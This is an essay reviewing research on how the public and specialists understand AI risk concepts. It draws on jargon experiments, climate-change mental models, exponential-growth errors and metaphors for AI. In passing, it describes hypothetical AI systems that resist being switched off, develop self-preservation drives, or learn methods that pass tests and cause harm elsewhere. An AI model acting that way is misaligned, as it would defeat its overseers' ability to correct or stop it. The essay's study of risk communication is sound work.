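Removing jargon is the natural way to fix confusing warnings. Olivia Bullock and colleagues (2019) and Hillary Shulman and colleagues (2020) tested the effects of jargon on the same 650 adults, so their two papers amount to one experiment. Participants read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Some paragraphs contained technical terms, such as "motion scaling and tremor reduction" to explain a robot's accuracy. The plain version explained that programming made the robot's movements more precise and less shaky.

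People who read the jargon found the text harder to process. Bullock and colleagues reported that these readers also resisted the message more, saw the technologies as riskier and were less willing to support their use. Shulman and colleagues found that the same readers felt less informed and less interested in science. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the difficult words must have come before the resistance. The result therefore supports Yudkowsky's suggestion that confusion can cause distrust, though the participants read the text on a screen and had no speaker to judge as arrogant.

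Participants who could see an underlined term's definition by moving the cursor over it found the text about as hard to read as participants who had no definitions. Jargon may put readers off before they get to the definition, or looking it up may interrupt them. The study measured only how easy the text felt, so the definitions may still have helped readers understand how the robot worked. Testing that would have required questions about the robot.

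If jargon makes a technology seem more dangerous, testing a warning by measuring readers' alarm can mislead. A warning full of jargon could score well because it confused readers, leaving them worried about AI in general without any idea of what might go wrong.

A familiar word can also change how people see a system. Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) ran two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, on systems that make or assist with decisions. Different participants read about the systems under different names, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" and "computer program". The name affected how complex people thought such a system was, how much they trusted it, and other judgements.

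Because only the name differed, this is a very clean test of anchoring. For writers, both names have drawbacks. "Computer program" is plain and accurate, but readers may picture a programmer who wrote every rule. "AI" avoids that picture but may make them think of a film robot instead. Langer and colleagues showed that the names matter, but not which one best helps people predict what a system will do. Another limit is that the systems in their studies made everyday decisions, and a name might have more or less influence on someone who is hearing about loss of control.

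### Why plain words may not be enough

Replacing a technical term with a common one helps a listener who lacks only the word much more than one who lacks the concept. In a surgical robot, for example, motion scaling turns a large movement of the surgeon's hand into a small movement of the instrument. Replacing "motion scaling" with "more precise" makes the text easier to read, but it describes the result without explaining how the robot achieves it.

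Short words can be hard to follow when they express an unfamiliar idea. Almost everyone knows the word "control", but a reader who learns that an ape controls a stick and that people control the ape may not see what the two have in common. Simplifying can also preserve the wrong detail. If a leaflet illustrates general AI with a system that builds its own chess program, some readers will conclude that an AI is general because it can build chess programs, rather than because it can do many different tasks.

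Suppose an AI researcher wants to tell the public that optimisation can produce objectives nobody intended. The table shows three attempts to say this in plainer words, and what someone might conclude from each if they think programmers write all of a system's rules.

| Wording | What this reader might conclude |
|---|---|
| Optimisation can produce objectives that nobody intended. | The subject is for mathematicians |
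| The computer learns to give the outputs we want. | Programmers tell it the right answers and it stores them |
| Engineers keep adjusting the system until it does what they want. | Engineers rewrite the rules until the program works, so they must know what the rules are |
| Nobody writes the rules this system follows. It starts as billions of random numbers, and a computer adjusts them again and again to improve its answers. Engineers can check the answers, but they can't read the numbers to see how it reached them. It may have picked up a method that works in their tests and does harm somewhere else. | Passing the tests doesn't prove that the system is safe, and the engineers can't just find the bad rule and delete it |

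The third wording is better than the second because "outputs" is slightly technical and "does what they want" is ordinary English. But both fit the reader's existing picture, so neither gives the reader a reason to change it. The last version is worded just as plainly, but it starts with a denial of the mistaken belief, followed by an explanation of what happens instead of rule-writing and what follows from that.

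Explaining the ideas behind a warning makes it longer. The last version runs to about 60 words and covers only two of the five ideas behind the switch-off warning: that training produces behaviour nobody wrote, and that developers can't read the result. At the same rate, all five would take about 150 words, or roughly a minute of speech, and the speaker would still have to connect them. That is too long for a headline, and a minister may not have the patience for it. A short warning can still be worth giving to someone who already has most of the ideas, so the right length depends more on the listener than on the subject.

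The reactions in the table are plausible guesses. Researchers could check them by giving randomly chosen readers one version each, then asking what a company should do if its system started behaving dangerously. A reader who answers that the programmers should correct the faulty line of code has understood every word but kept the old mental model. The ratings in the jargon experiment would not have detected this problem, because they measured how easy a text felt, and this reader probably found the text very easy.

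## Interviews and surveys on which concepts people have

The simplest way to find out which concepts people have is to ask them, but the question can change their answers. Asking in a poll whether spray cans cause global warming suggests a cause that some people would never have thought of. Asking which technical terms people know can also mislead, since someone can know a word without having the concept.

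### From an expert diagram to a tested message

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the mental models approach, which lets people talk freely before they answer a questionnaire. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) start from the rule that a message should tell people what they need to know and don't already know. They write that communicators often break this rule by asking technical experts what the public should hear and then sending the draft to colleagues who may know little about the audience.

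The method is easiest to explain with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. The researchers begin with the decision that the message should help people make, such as whether to test their home. They ask householders about their aims and options, and scientists about the evidence. They then draw the evidence as an influence diagram, in which an arrow joins two factors if knowing one should change a prediction about the other. A radon diagram might have arrows from the soil, the cracks in the foundations and the ventilation to the amount of gas indoors, and from the gas to the risk of cancer. The writers can leave out any factor that has no path to an outcome householders care about.

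The next step is an open interview, in which the interviewer asks people to say what they know about radon and only later prompts them about parts of the diagram they haven't mentioned. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff report that people assumed radon contaminated a house for a long time, as toxic waste contaminates soil, when a householder can readily fix the problem. Someone who believes the contamination is long-lasting may see no point in testing. A poll on whether people had heard of radon would not have revealed this belief.

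Interviews take a long time, so researchers can hold only a few dozen. In *Risk Communication*, Morgan and colleagues therefore follow them with a questionnaire to measure how common each belief is in a larger sample. They compare people's beliefs with the expert diagram, then draft a message that builds on what people have right, fills the gaps and corrects the mistakes. A message about radon might explain that the gas decays within days, so a house becomes safe once less of it gets in.

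Finally, the writers test the draft. In the simplest test, people from the intended audience read it and say whatever comes to mind. These readers may misunderstand a sentence or look for something that isn't there. The writers then revise the draft and test it again.

Sometimes the experts' diagram is the one with the gap. In Kenya, farmers rejected a chemical dip that would have made chicken carcasses safer to eat. According to the article in Issues in Science and Technology, the experts hadn't known that shoppers were afraid of the chemicals and didn't want to buy the treated meat. Explaining the dip to the farmers again would have achieved little. The method can therefore reveal disagreement as well as confusion, if researchers treat an unexpected answer as a possible objection.

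The expert diagram would be hard to draw for AI because specialists disagree so much about loss of control. Researchers could mark the disputed arrows, but they could not then count a member of the public as mistaken for leaving one out.

### Global warming, spray cans and the ozone hole

Interviews about climate change showed that people can accept a warning without understanding it. Bostrom and colleagues (1994), in *What Do People Know About Global Climate-Change*, found that interviewees thought global warming was bad and very likely, and many believed it had already begun. But they tended to confuse the greenhouse effect with the thinning of the ozone layer, a separate problem in which certain chemicals damage the part of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. They often blamed global warming on spray cans and pollution in general, and expected it to cause more skin cancer. Many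 took "greenhouse effect" literally, as a hot and steamy climate.

Blaming spray cans had some basis, since the chemicals that damage ozone also trap heat. But the United States had banned those chemicals from most sprays in 1978, and the people interviewed seemed largely unaware of this. Their mistakes affected the remedies they proposed, which were mostly general pollution controls and rarely involved carbon dioxide or energy use. A public that thinks this way might pay for cleaner factory chimneys without addressing the main cause of warming. A poll on whether people were worried about warming would not have revealed these mistakes.

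For *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (1994), Read, Bostrom and colleagues turned the interview material into a questionnaire and found similar gaps among well-educated people. For *Now What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (2010), Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to a similarly educated sample in 2009. These respondents rarely mentioned ozone depletion as a cause of warming, and far more of them than in the first sample named energy use without prompting. They had also begun to distinguish measures against climate change from good environmental habits in general. Many still didn't fully appreciate that the main cause is carbon dioxide, or that most of it comes from burning fossil fuels.

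So a public can at least partly acquire a new concept within 17 years. The researchers link the change to the huge growth in attention to climate change, which is plausible, but comparing two samples can't establish the cause.

*Now what do people know about global climate change?* (Bostrom, Reynolds and Hudson, 2011) reports on 56 interviews in the American Pacific Northwest in 2008. People named ozone depletion as a cause of climate change almost as often as carbon dioxide. The most common answer was "pollution", which 60% gave. When the interviewers asked what kind, some people meant coal and oil, but others meant irrelevant things such as littering. *Large gaps found in public understanding of climate change* (2010) reports a national survey by Yale University in which large majorities wrongly blamed the ozone hole and spray cans.

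The samples may explain part of the difference, since the 2009 respondents were unusually well educated. The form of the question probably matters too, because it is easier to agree with a pollster's suggestion that the ozone hole causes warming than to come up with the idea unprompted. A pollster could therefore offer the wrong answer to make the public look more ignorant, or ask an open question to show progress.

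Thinking of carbon dioxide as ordinary pollution also leads people to misjudge how long it lasts. Smog and similar pollutants leave the air within hours or days, but much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays for centuries. In *Public Perceptions of How Long Air Pollution and Carbon Dioxide Remain in the Atmosphere* (2018), Dryden, Morgan and colleagues asked 119 people near Pittsburgh and 1,013 people online how long air pollution and carbon dioxide would each take to return to their old levels if all emissions stopped. More than 70% gave the same answer for both, typically decades, which is far too long for smog and far too short for carbon dioxide. About a quarter of respondents thought that if climate change proved serious, people could stop it when it happened, as they had with air pollution.

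Campaigners and officials may have encouraged this mistake by calling carbon dioxide a pollutant. The word has practical advantages, since American law allows the government to regulate air pollutants. But it also suggests that the air will soon clear once emissions stop.

The Pittsburgh survey suggests that agreement with scientists is an imperfect measure of understanding. Among the 69 people who correctly thought that humans were the main cause of climate change, 54% also wrongly thought that spray cans were a significant cause, compared with 22% of the 41 people who blamed nature. These groups are small, but one possible explanation is that people who already believe humans are warming the planet may be readier to accept any human activity as a cause.

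### Why the level keeps rising

Even a person who knows that carbon dioxide causes warming may misjudge how far emissions have to fall. That calculation needs the concept of accumulation: the level of something changes by the difference between what flows in and what flows out. For a level $L$, with inflow $I$ and outflow $O$ during year $t$,

$$L_{t+1} = L_t + I_t - O_t$$

If a bath gains 10 litres a year from the tap and loses 5 down the drain, the water rises by 5 litres a year. Turning the tap down to 8 litres a year slows the rise to 3. A bath that starts with 100 litres would hold 150 after ten years with the tap at 10, and 130 with the tap at 8. The water stops rising only when the tap is down to 5.

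Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested whether highly educated people would apply this idea. They gave 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a description of how emissions affect the atmosphere, taken from a summary that climate scientists had written for policymakers. They also told the students that carbon dioxide emissions were about double the amount that oceans and plants removed. The students then considered a future in which the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rises gradually and levels off by 2100. They sketched how much carbon dioxide oceans and plants would remove each year, and then the emissions that would produce this future.

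For the concentration to level off, emissions must equal removal. Yet 84% of the students drew lines that broke the rule of accumulation, and nearly two-thirds drew emissions staying above removal while the concentration held steady. Three-fifths of these students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Many seem to have matched the shapes of the lines, assuming that emissions should rise and level off as the concentration does.

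These students would surely have known that a bath overflows if it fills faster than it drains. Perhaps the graph confused them, or they didn't know enough about climate. Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and John Sterman (2009) tested such explanations with simpler problems, such as a chart of people entering and leaving a department store. Fewer than half the participants could work out when the store was fullest, though this required no scientific knowledge. Cronin and colleagues concluded that poor graph reading and lack of motivation didn't explain the error.

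A person can have an idea in one setting and fail to reason with it in another. For someone trying to communicate a risk, this is much the same as if the person lacked the idea. The students had already read the relevant facts about climate, so repeating them would probably not have helped, but reminding them of the bath might have. The same reasoning applies to AI models that companies release for anyone to download. If a government slows new releases, the number of models in circulation still goes up, and the government can't easily recall existing copies.

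### One hour, seven hours or sixty-four

People also underestimate growth that compounds. In experiments by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975), participants saw a series of numbers, such as a pollution index that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years, and predicted a later value. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so after another five years the index should reach about 22,000. Often, two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct figure. Neither being told about exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience of growing quantities improved their predictions.

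The same error could lead someone to misjudge AI progress. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would need. Suppose a system can manage tasks of up to one hour today and the limit doubles every four months. Two years contain six doublings, so the limit would then be

$$1 \times 2^{24/4} = 64 \text{ hours}$$

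Someone who expects the limit to grow by one hour every four months would predict seven.

| Months from now | Limit if it doubles (hours) | Limit if it gains an hour each time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 20 | 32 | 6 |
| 24 | 64 | 7 |

The two predictions stay within an hour of each other for the first eight months, so early experience would hardly reveal the mistake. By the end of the second year, one is seven hours and the other is 64. A minister who expects seven hours might reasonably plan for a tool that saves staff a day's work, but at 64 hours it could do a job that takes a person more than a week.

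The four-month figure is roughly right for recent progress but far from certain. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that systems complete 80% of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) used tasks that systems complete half the time, and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Over two years, a one-hour time horizon would grow to about 11 hours if it doubled every seven months, and to nearly 300 hours if it doubled every 89 days. METR has said that its current tasks can't reliably measure limits above 16 hours.

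Someone may give a low forecast because they don't understand doubling or because they expect the trend to slow down. A researcher could separate these cases by asking what the figure would be if the doubling continued, and then whether the respondent thinks it will. Only a wrong answer to the first question suggests that the respondent lacks the concept.

### What people say AI is

Researchers who ask people what AI is have mostly recorded the answers and sorted them into types. The question lacks the kind of correct answer that makes mistakes easy to count in questions about how a bathtub fills or how a quantity grows by doubling.

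*I Don't Know, Is AI Also Used in Airbags?* (Alizadeh, Stevens and Esau, 2021) analyses 50 interviews held in German before ChatGPT existed. The interviewers asked people how they would explain AI to a friend and what they would expect of a door or a bank account with AI in it. The answers described AI in six ways: as something that carries out a programmed task, makes its own decisions, behaves like a human, simulates human abilities, surpasses human intelligence or learns by itself.

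Half of the participants mentioned learning. One explained that a computer could learn what a cat looks like from a million pictures, which is close to the idea that a system's behaviour comes from training rather than from a programmer's instructions. Another said that AI depended on the programs people implemented. Some who talked about learning didn't say how it worked, so their use of the word is weak evidence that they understood the process.

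The questions about the door and the bank account revealed more than the definitions did, because people had to predict what an unfamiliar system would do. Half expected the door just to open and close automatically. The most common expectation for the bank account was that it would make decisions, such as stopping its owner from overspending. People's idea of AI seems to depend on the object they are asked about. A warning about "AI" might therefore make one listener think of the door and another think of the bank account, and only the second would be ready to hear about a system that acts against its user's wishes.

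The sample was young and educated, with an average age of 28, and the interviewers were students who questioned people they knew, so the interviews are a good source of possible beliefs but not of how common they are. *Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025) reports two national US surveys that asked people to define AI. Workers asked about AI in the workplace emphasised efficiency and automation, while the general public linked it to various everyday technologies. The researchers called these conceptions "nuanced yet limited". That is fair, though a person who says that AI saves time at work may know much more than fits in a short answer.

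People also use AI without calling it AI. In an older survey by the software company Pegasystems, which Alizadeh and colleagues cite, 34% of 5,000 consumers said they had used AI, while 84% had. This is a gap in labelling, since a person who doesn't know that a spam filter uses AI may still understand that a system can learn from examples. Pollsters who ask about terms such as "superintelligence" would get more useful results if they also asked what each term implies in a new case.

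*Reflection of Its Creators* (Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. The two groups had similar perceptions of AI, though they expressed them slightly differently. Both talked about what separates humans from machines, and about AI as something that people make and use. This is evidence against a large general gap between how experts and the public think about AI. It is weaker evidence about whether they share the ideas behind the switch-off warning, because two people can agree that AI reflects its creators while one imagines a creator writing rules and the other imagines training data.

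A larger comparison by a German team, *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), did find differences, though mainly in how people judge AI. The team asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 of 71 possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs or considering humans a threat. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, and felt more positive about them overall.

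The public also gave risk more weight in their overall judgements, counting it half as much as benefit, while the experts counted it only a third as much. In a simplified case where both groups rate a development 3 for benefit and 3 for risk, the public's overall score would be $3 - 3/2 = 1.5$ and the experts' would be $3 - 3/3 = 2$. The groups would disagree on how good the technology is despite agreeing on its benefits and risks. A lesson on how AI works would not remove this kind of disagreement, which the rival explanation predicts.

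These experts knew far more about AI than the public and saw less risk in it, so knowing more about AI doesn't always make people more worried. If some people dismiss the warning about loss of control because they lack certain concepts, those concepts must be narrower than general expertise in AI.

### Specialists who don't know the terms

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured that narrower knowledge among specialists. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses, or about 10%. Respondents had to have at least graduate-level training or a year's professional experience in machine learning. They rated their familiarity with eight terms, four of them from AI safety, as "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" or "know it well".

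| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means | 63% | 21% |
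| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who knew it fairly well or well, and another 16% knew a little about it. The remaining 63% had either never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more, so the share who had heard of it is between 37% and 100%.

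Even the correct figures measure only whether people know the term. Field also asked about terms from mainstream machine learning, and 43% of respondents had never heard of "empirical risk minimisation" or had only heard of it. The term means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training examples, which many machine-learning researchers do every day. Some of the 43% must have been using the idea without knowing its name. The same could be true of instrumental convergence. Half of the respondents agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, though far fewer knew the term well.

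That statement is a poor test of the concept. A specialist who understands instrumental convergence might reject its claim that the drives will emerge "spontaneously", because staying switched on would be a means to a goal rather than a spontaneous drive.

Specialists also don't need to know the term "instrumental convergence" well to be concerned. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, so at least 40% of the sample must have been in both groups.

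### Does familiarity lead to concern?

Respondents who knew more safety terms tended to be more concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion.

Other comparisons show the same pattern. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those who knew instrumental convergence that well, 29% thought that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about two dozen people in the survey knew instrumental convergence that well, so the gap between 29% and 41% amounts to about three people.

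Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises. But the causation could easily run the other way, since researchers who already worry about catastrophe have more reason to read papers on instrumental convergence than those who find the idea silly. Someone unfamiliar with the research may also have a sensible reason for dismissing it, such as a belief that current methods won't lead to very capable AI. Only 27% of the respondents thought that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the survey as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

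The safety researchers in the sample make the correlation even harder to interpret. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. The percentages for respondents' jobs are consistent with a total of 86 answers, eight of them from safety researchers. The safety researchers knew the safety terms much better than the others, and their average agreement that risks are overstated was 1.57 on the five-point scale, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry.

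A rough calculation shows how much eight people could matter. Suppose that, among safety researchers and among everyone else taken separately, familiarity has nothing to do with opinion. The difference between the two groups would still produce a correlation of

$$r = \frac{p(1-p)\,d_x\,d_y}{s_x\,s_y}$$

Here $p$ is the share of safety researchers (0.093), $d_x$ and $d_y$ are how far their averages differ from everyone else's in familiarity and opinion, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the two ratings, a measure of how widely they vary. The gap in opinion is about −1.7 points, and the standard deviation for opinion is 1.19. If the safety researchers were two points more familiar with the term, and the standard deviation for familiarity was 1.3, then

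$$r = \frac{0.093 \times 0.907 \times 2 \times (-1.7)}{1.3 \times 1.19} \approx -0.19$$

That is most of the survey's correlation of −0.23. The safety researchers could therefore have created the correlation, but this doesn't prove that they did, because the two figures for familiarity are assumptions. A correlation among the other respondents alone would be much better evidence, though it could still be skewed by who chose to answer. Nine in ten of those invited did not, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

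### Four readings and little change

An experiment can avoid reverse causation by giving the information to people chosen at random. Field tried this within the same survey, assigning each specialist one of four short readings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment; an excerpt from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an influential essay mostly about the risks of other technologies; part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future of AI; or a Wired article about preventing the misuse of AI. The Wired article served as a baseline because it didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents rated nine statements about AI before and after reading.

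Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Readers rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but even the most alarming texts changed opinions about as little as the Wired article did. Taken at face value, these results are evidence against the idea that specialists dismiss the risk because nobody has explained it to them.

It is weak evidence, though, because the test was small. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, a simple comparison between two texts would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading is more sensitive, but it could still miss a modest change. Academics and safety researchers differed by 1.7 points on whether risks are overstated, so a reading could have closed a quarter of that gap without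 producing a clear result.

The readings also differed in author, subject and tone, not just in the concepts they explained, and Field compared people's opinions rather than what they had learned. The ratings therefore can't show whether a specialist who stayed unconcerned had failed to understand the concept or had understood it and disagreed.

One specialist objected in a written comment that the text extrapolated naively from a graph. By the same logic, the specialist added, Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to hold more transistors, would eventually produce transistors smaller than the smallest length that has meaning in physics. This person clearly understood exponential growth and expected it to stop.

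## How people compare AI to weapons, apps and film robots

The specialist who brought up Moore's law was judging AI by comparing it with something familiar, computer chips. People without technical training compare it with calculators, dogs and film robots. These comparisons can reveal more than definitions, because calling AI a weapon or an app also implies something about who controls it and how to stop it.

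### What Americans say AI is like

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,000 Americans a month for a total of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?", told participants that accuracy didn't matter, and had them complete a sentence beginning "AI is like". Software grouped the 11,790 usable answers by meaning, and the researchers then merged the groups by hand into 20 categories.

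Participants most often compared AI to a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant (8%) or a robot (8%). Tools, search engines, computers and libraries together made up nearly a third of the answers. One participant compared AI to a librarian who could recite every book on the shelves, which fits the common belief that a chatbot looks up its answers.

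Some of the rarer comparisons are closer to the ideas behind the switch-off warning. About 2% of participants compared AI to an animal. One described teaching a dog tricks by rewarding it, which is roughly how training can produce behaviour that no programmer wrote. Another chose a tame wolf, because it is "really cool but has potential to be dangerous". A further 2% compared AI to a lifeform, such as a plant, that grows and might escape human control.

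The robot category includes very different ideas. One person mentioned the Terminator, but another described a robot that tries to think and has no feelings, which is nearly the opposite of the film's plot. The 8% is therefore not the share of Americans who picture a film when they hear about AI.

None of the 20 categories is a weapon. Comparisons with weapons were probably rare, since thieves got their own category with only 57 answers, although the researchers left about a tenth of the answers unsorted. But Cheng and colleagues asked how AI works, and calling something a weapon describes what it is for. A person who worries that armies will use AI might still have answered "a calculator". If the question had been what the dangers of AI are like, many people might have named weapons.

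Human-like metaphors became 34% more common over the period (a rise from 30% of answers to 40% would be about that size). More people compared AI to an assistant, a teacher or a friend, and fewer to a computer or a search engine. The metaphors also implied more warmth and slightly less competence. The researchers identified human-like metaphors by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". By this test "AI is a teacher" is human-like, even if the person only meant that AI explains things well. The rise is therefore weak evidence that more people think AI is conscious. It may be better evidence that people had started to see AI as something that does jobs for them, which is a step towards the concept of an agent.

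People who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. The metaphors may not have caused this difference, since someone who already resents AI companies has a reason to choose "thief".

These answers are now two years old, and AI agents have since become much more common. The scholar behind the blog Making Science Public (2025) listed metaphors for AI in August 2024 and found that most expressed wonder or usefulness, such as "oracle" and "digital assistant". A little over a year later, the scholar thought the metaphors had shifted, though this was one reader's impression of the literature rather than a survey. In a companion post, *Metaphors for AI* (2025), the scholar notes that recent studies keep finding people torn between seeing AI as a practical tool and as a threat to human existence.

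Weapons and films both appear in public writing about AI. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used software to find recurring topics in millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts about AI from 2018 to 2024. One topic in the news centred on words such as "missiles" and "military", and one on Twitter centred on "killerrobots", "putin" and "pentagon". Another Twitter topic included "robocop" and "terminator". The list doesn't show how common each topic was. Much of the writing about missiles may also be about armies' actual use of AI in weapons, rather than a comparison of AI to weapons.

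AI professionals make some of the milder comparisons themselves. Anthis and colleagues also interviewed 57 people who work in AI, some of whom described how they explain their jobs to their families. A data scientist called Deepak lets his family think he does something like software engineering, because several of his uncles work in software and, like him, spend all day on a laptop. Meera tells her family that she sells data. These are sensible answers for relatives, but they give them no reason to think that AI differs from other software.

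### Why the ozone hole caught on

People who warn about a danger want a comparison that spreads by itself, as the ozone hole did. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar asked why the public had gained some understanding of ozone depletion but not of climate change, when few people knew much science. He thought ozone depletion fitted what he called bridging metaphors, simple images already familiar from popular culture, and produced a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate and concrete danger that mattered in everyday life.

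The ozone hole was pictured as a hole in a shield that lets deadly rays through. The New American's *Ozone hole again in the news but minus the alarmism* quotes Ungar linking this image to the shields on spaceships in Hollywood productions. Anyone who had watched *Star Trek* knew what happens when the shields fail. Climate change had no image as simple. To understand it, a person would first have to learn that a colourless gas lets sunlight in and slows the escape of heat, and even then the result is a gradual change in averages.

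The ozone hole metaphor was not very accurate. Meira Cartea (2016) points out in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* that the dark spot over Antarctica is a graphic made from numerical data, although many people take it for a photograph of a real hole. The ozone there gets thinner but doesn't vanish. Yet the picture suggested the right remedy, which was to stop damaging the ozone layer. Whether a comparison suggests the right remedy seems a better test of it than whether every detail matches.

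Ungar's two cases differ in too many ways to show how much the metaphor contributed. Meira Cartea gives two other reasons why the ozone issue succeeded with the public. Campaigners blamed spray cans, a household item that people could give up without changing how they lived. The harmful chemicals also came from only a few industries, which could profit from selling substitutes. Governments agreed to phase out those chemicals in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and cheap substitutes probably did more for that agreement than the metaphor did. Ungar explains more convincingly why ordinary people talked about ozone than why governments acted.

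The metaphor also misled people about climate change, which reached the public about a decade after ozone. Many thought the sun's heat was getting in through the hole. In Spain, the share who agreed that climate change is a consequence of the ozone hole rose from 59% in 2000 to 71.1% in 2013, according to Meira Cartea. The pollsters supplied the statement, which probably inflated the figures, but agreement still grew while scientists were explaining climate change more than ever.

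People use the film robots they already know to understand warnings about AI, much as they used the ozone hole to understand climate change. The genie, which is also familiar, may be a better comparison. About 4% of Cheng and colleagues' participants compared AI to a genie or a similar magical being. Most had its powers in mind, but many people also know stories in which a wish comes true exactly as worded and ruins the person who made it. Stuart Russell has made the same point about AI with the legend of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then couldn't eat. These stories show, without needing a villain, that what someone asks for can differ from what they want. But people usually conclude that the wish should be worded more carefully, which wouldn't help developers fix a system if training has given it a goal that nobody worded.

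### Two lessons from nuclear weapons

People in official debates compare AI to the nuclear bomb more often than to a genie. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law, collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023). Two draw on nuclear weapons. One treats AI as a weapon, possibly one of mass destruction, and the other as a critical strategic asset that a state must have because its rivals might get it.

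The two weapon comparisons support opposite policies. If AI is like a weapon of mass destruction, governments should agree to limit it and send inspectors, but if it is like the atomic bomb in 1942, a government should build it before anyone else does.

Officials and company heads have drawn both lessons. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency to American senators as a precedent for international oversight. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or surpasses people. The White House titled its July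 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

The race comparison has also spread beyond governments. Making Science Public reports that studies of the media found writers describing AI development as a war, a race or a dance, while research on the European Union's AI Act found metaphors of journeys, wars and tools. Writers can use such words without much thought, so counting them can't show that a metaphor led anyone to choose a policy. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports Maas's advice that policymakers should choose their metaphors deliberately. Someone who calls AI a "generally enabling technology", like electricity, will ask how to spread it, whereas someone who calls it a strategic asset will ask how to keep it from rivals.

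Calling AI development a race implies that the winner will control what it builds. A country that builds the first superintelligence but can't correct or stop it gains nothing by winning. We can't tell from the word "race" alone whether an official who uses it lacks the concept of loss of control. He may understand it very well and think racing is safer because his rival would take fewer precautions.

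Comparing AI to a weapon leaves out the same possibility, because a weapon needs somebody to use it. Anthis and colleagues interviewed professionals including Paul, who had served on an AI ethics committee at a large international organisation. He said the committee ended in stalemate. In his view, an AI that does as it was told can't be an agent of evil, and the culprit is the person who gave the order. That rule works well for a missile, but it doesn't cover a system that does something harmful nobody ordered, which is the case the warning is about.

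Nuclear arms control also depends on counting. Inspectors can count warheads and weigh uranium, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy in hours and hide on ordinary disks. The comparison works better for the specialised chips used to train the largest models, which are physical objects, and only a few firms can make the most advanced ones. A treaty modelled on nuclear inspections would have to track the chips.

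Weapons don't always alarm people as campaigners hope. Maas cites an argument that pictures of terrible injuries helped the campaigns to ban landmines and blinding lasers, but did less for the campaign against "killer robots". One possible reason is that landmines had already injured thousands of people whom campaigners could photograph.

### What each comparison gets right and wrong

*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), by a computer scientist on the blog Windows on Theory, objects to all such comparisons. It argues that modern AI is fundamentally new and that articles claiming it is "just like X" can mislead readers who aren't scientists. No comparison fits completely, but Moscovici's theory of anchoring predicts that listeners who aren't given one will supply their own, which may be the Terminator. Speakers can at least choose a comparison with tolerable faults and explain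 where it fails.

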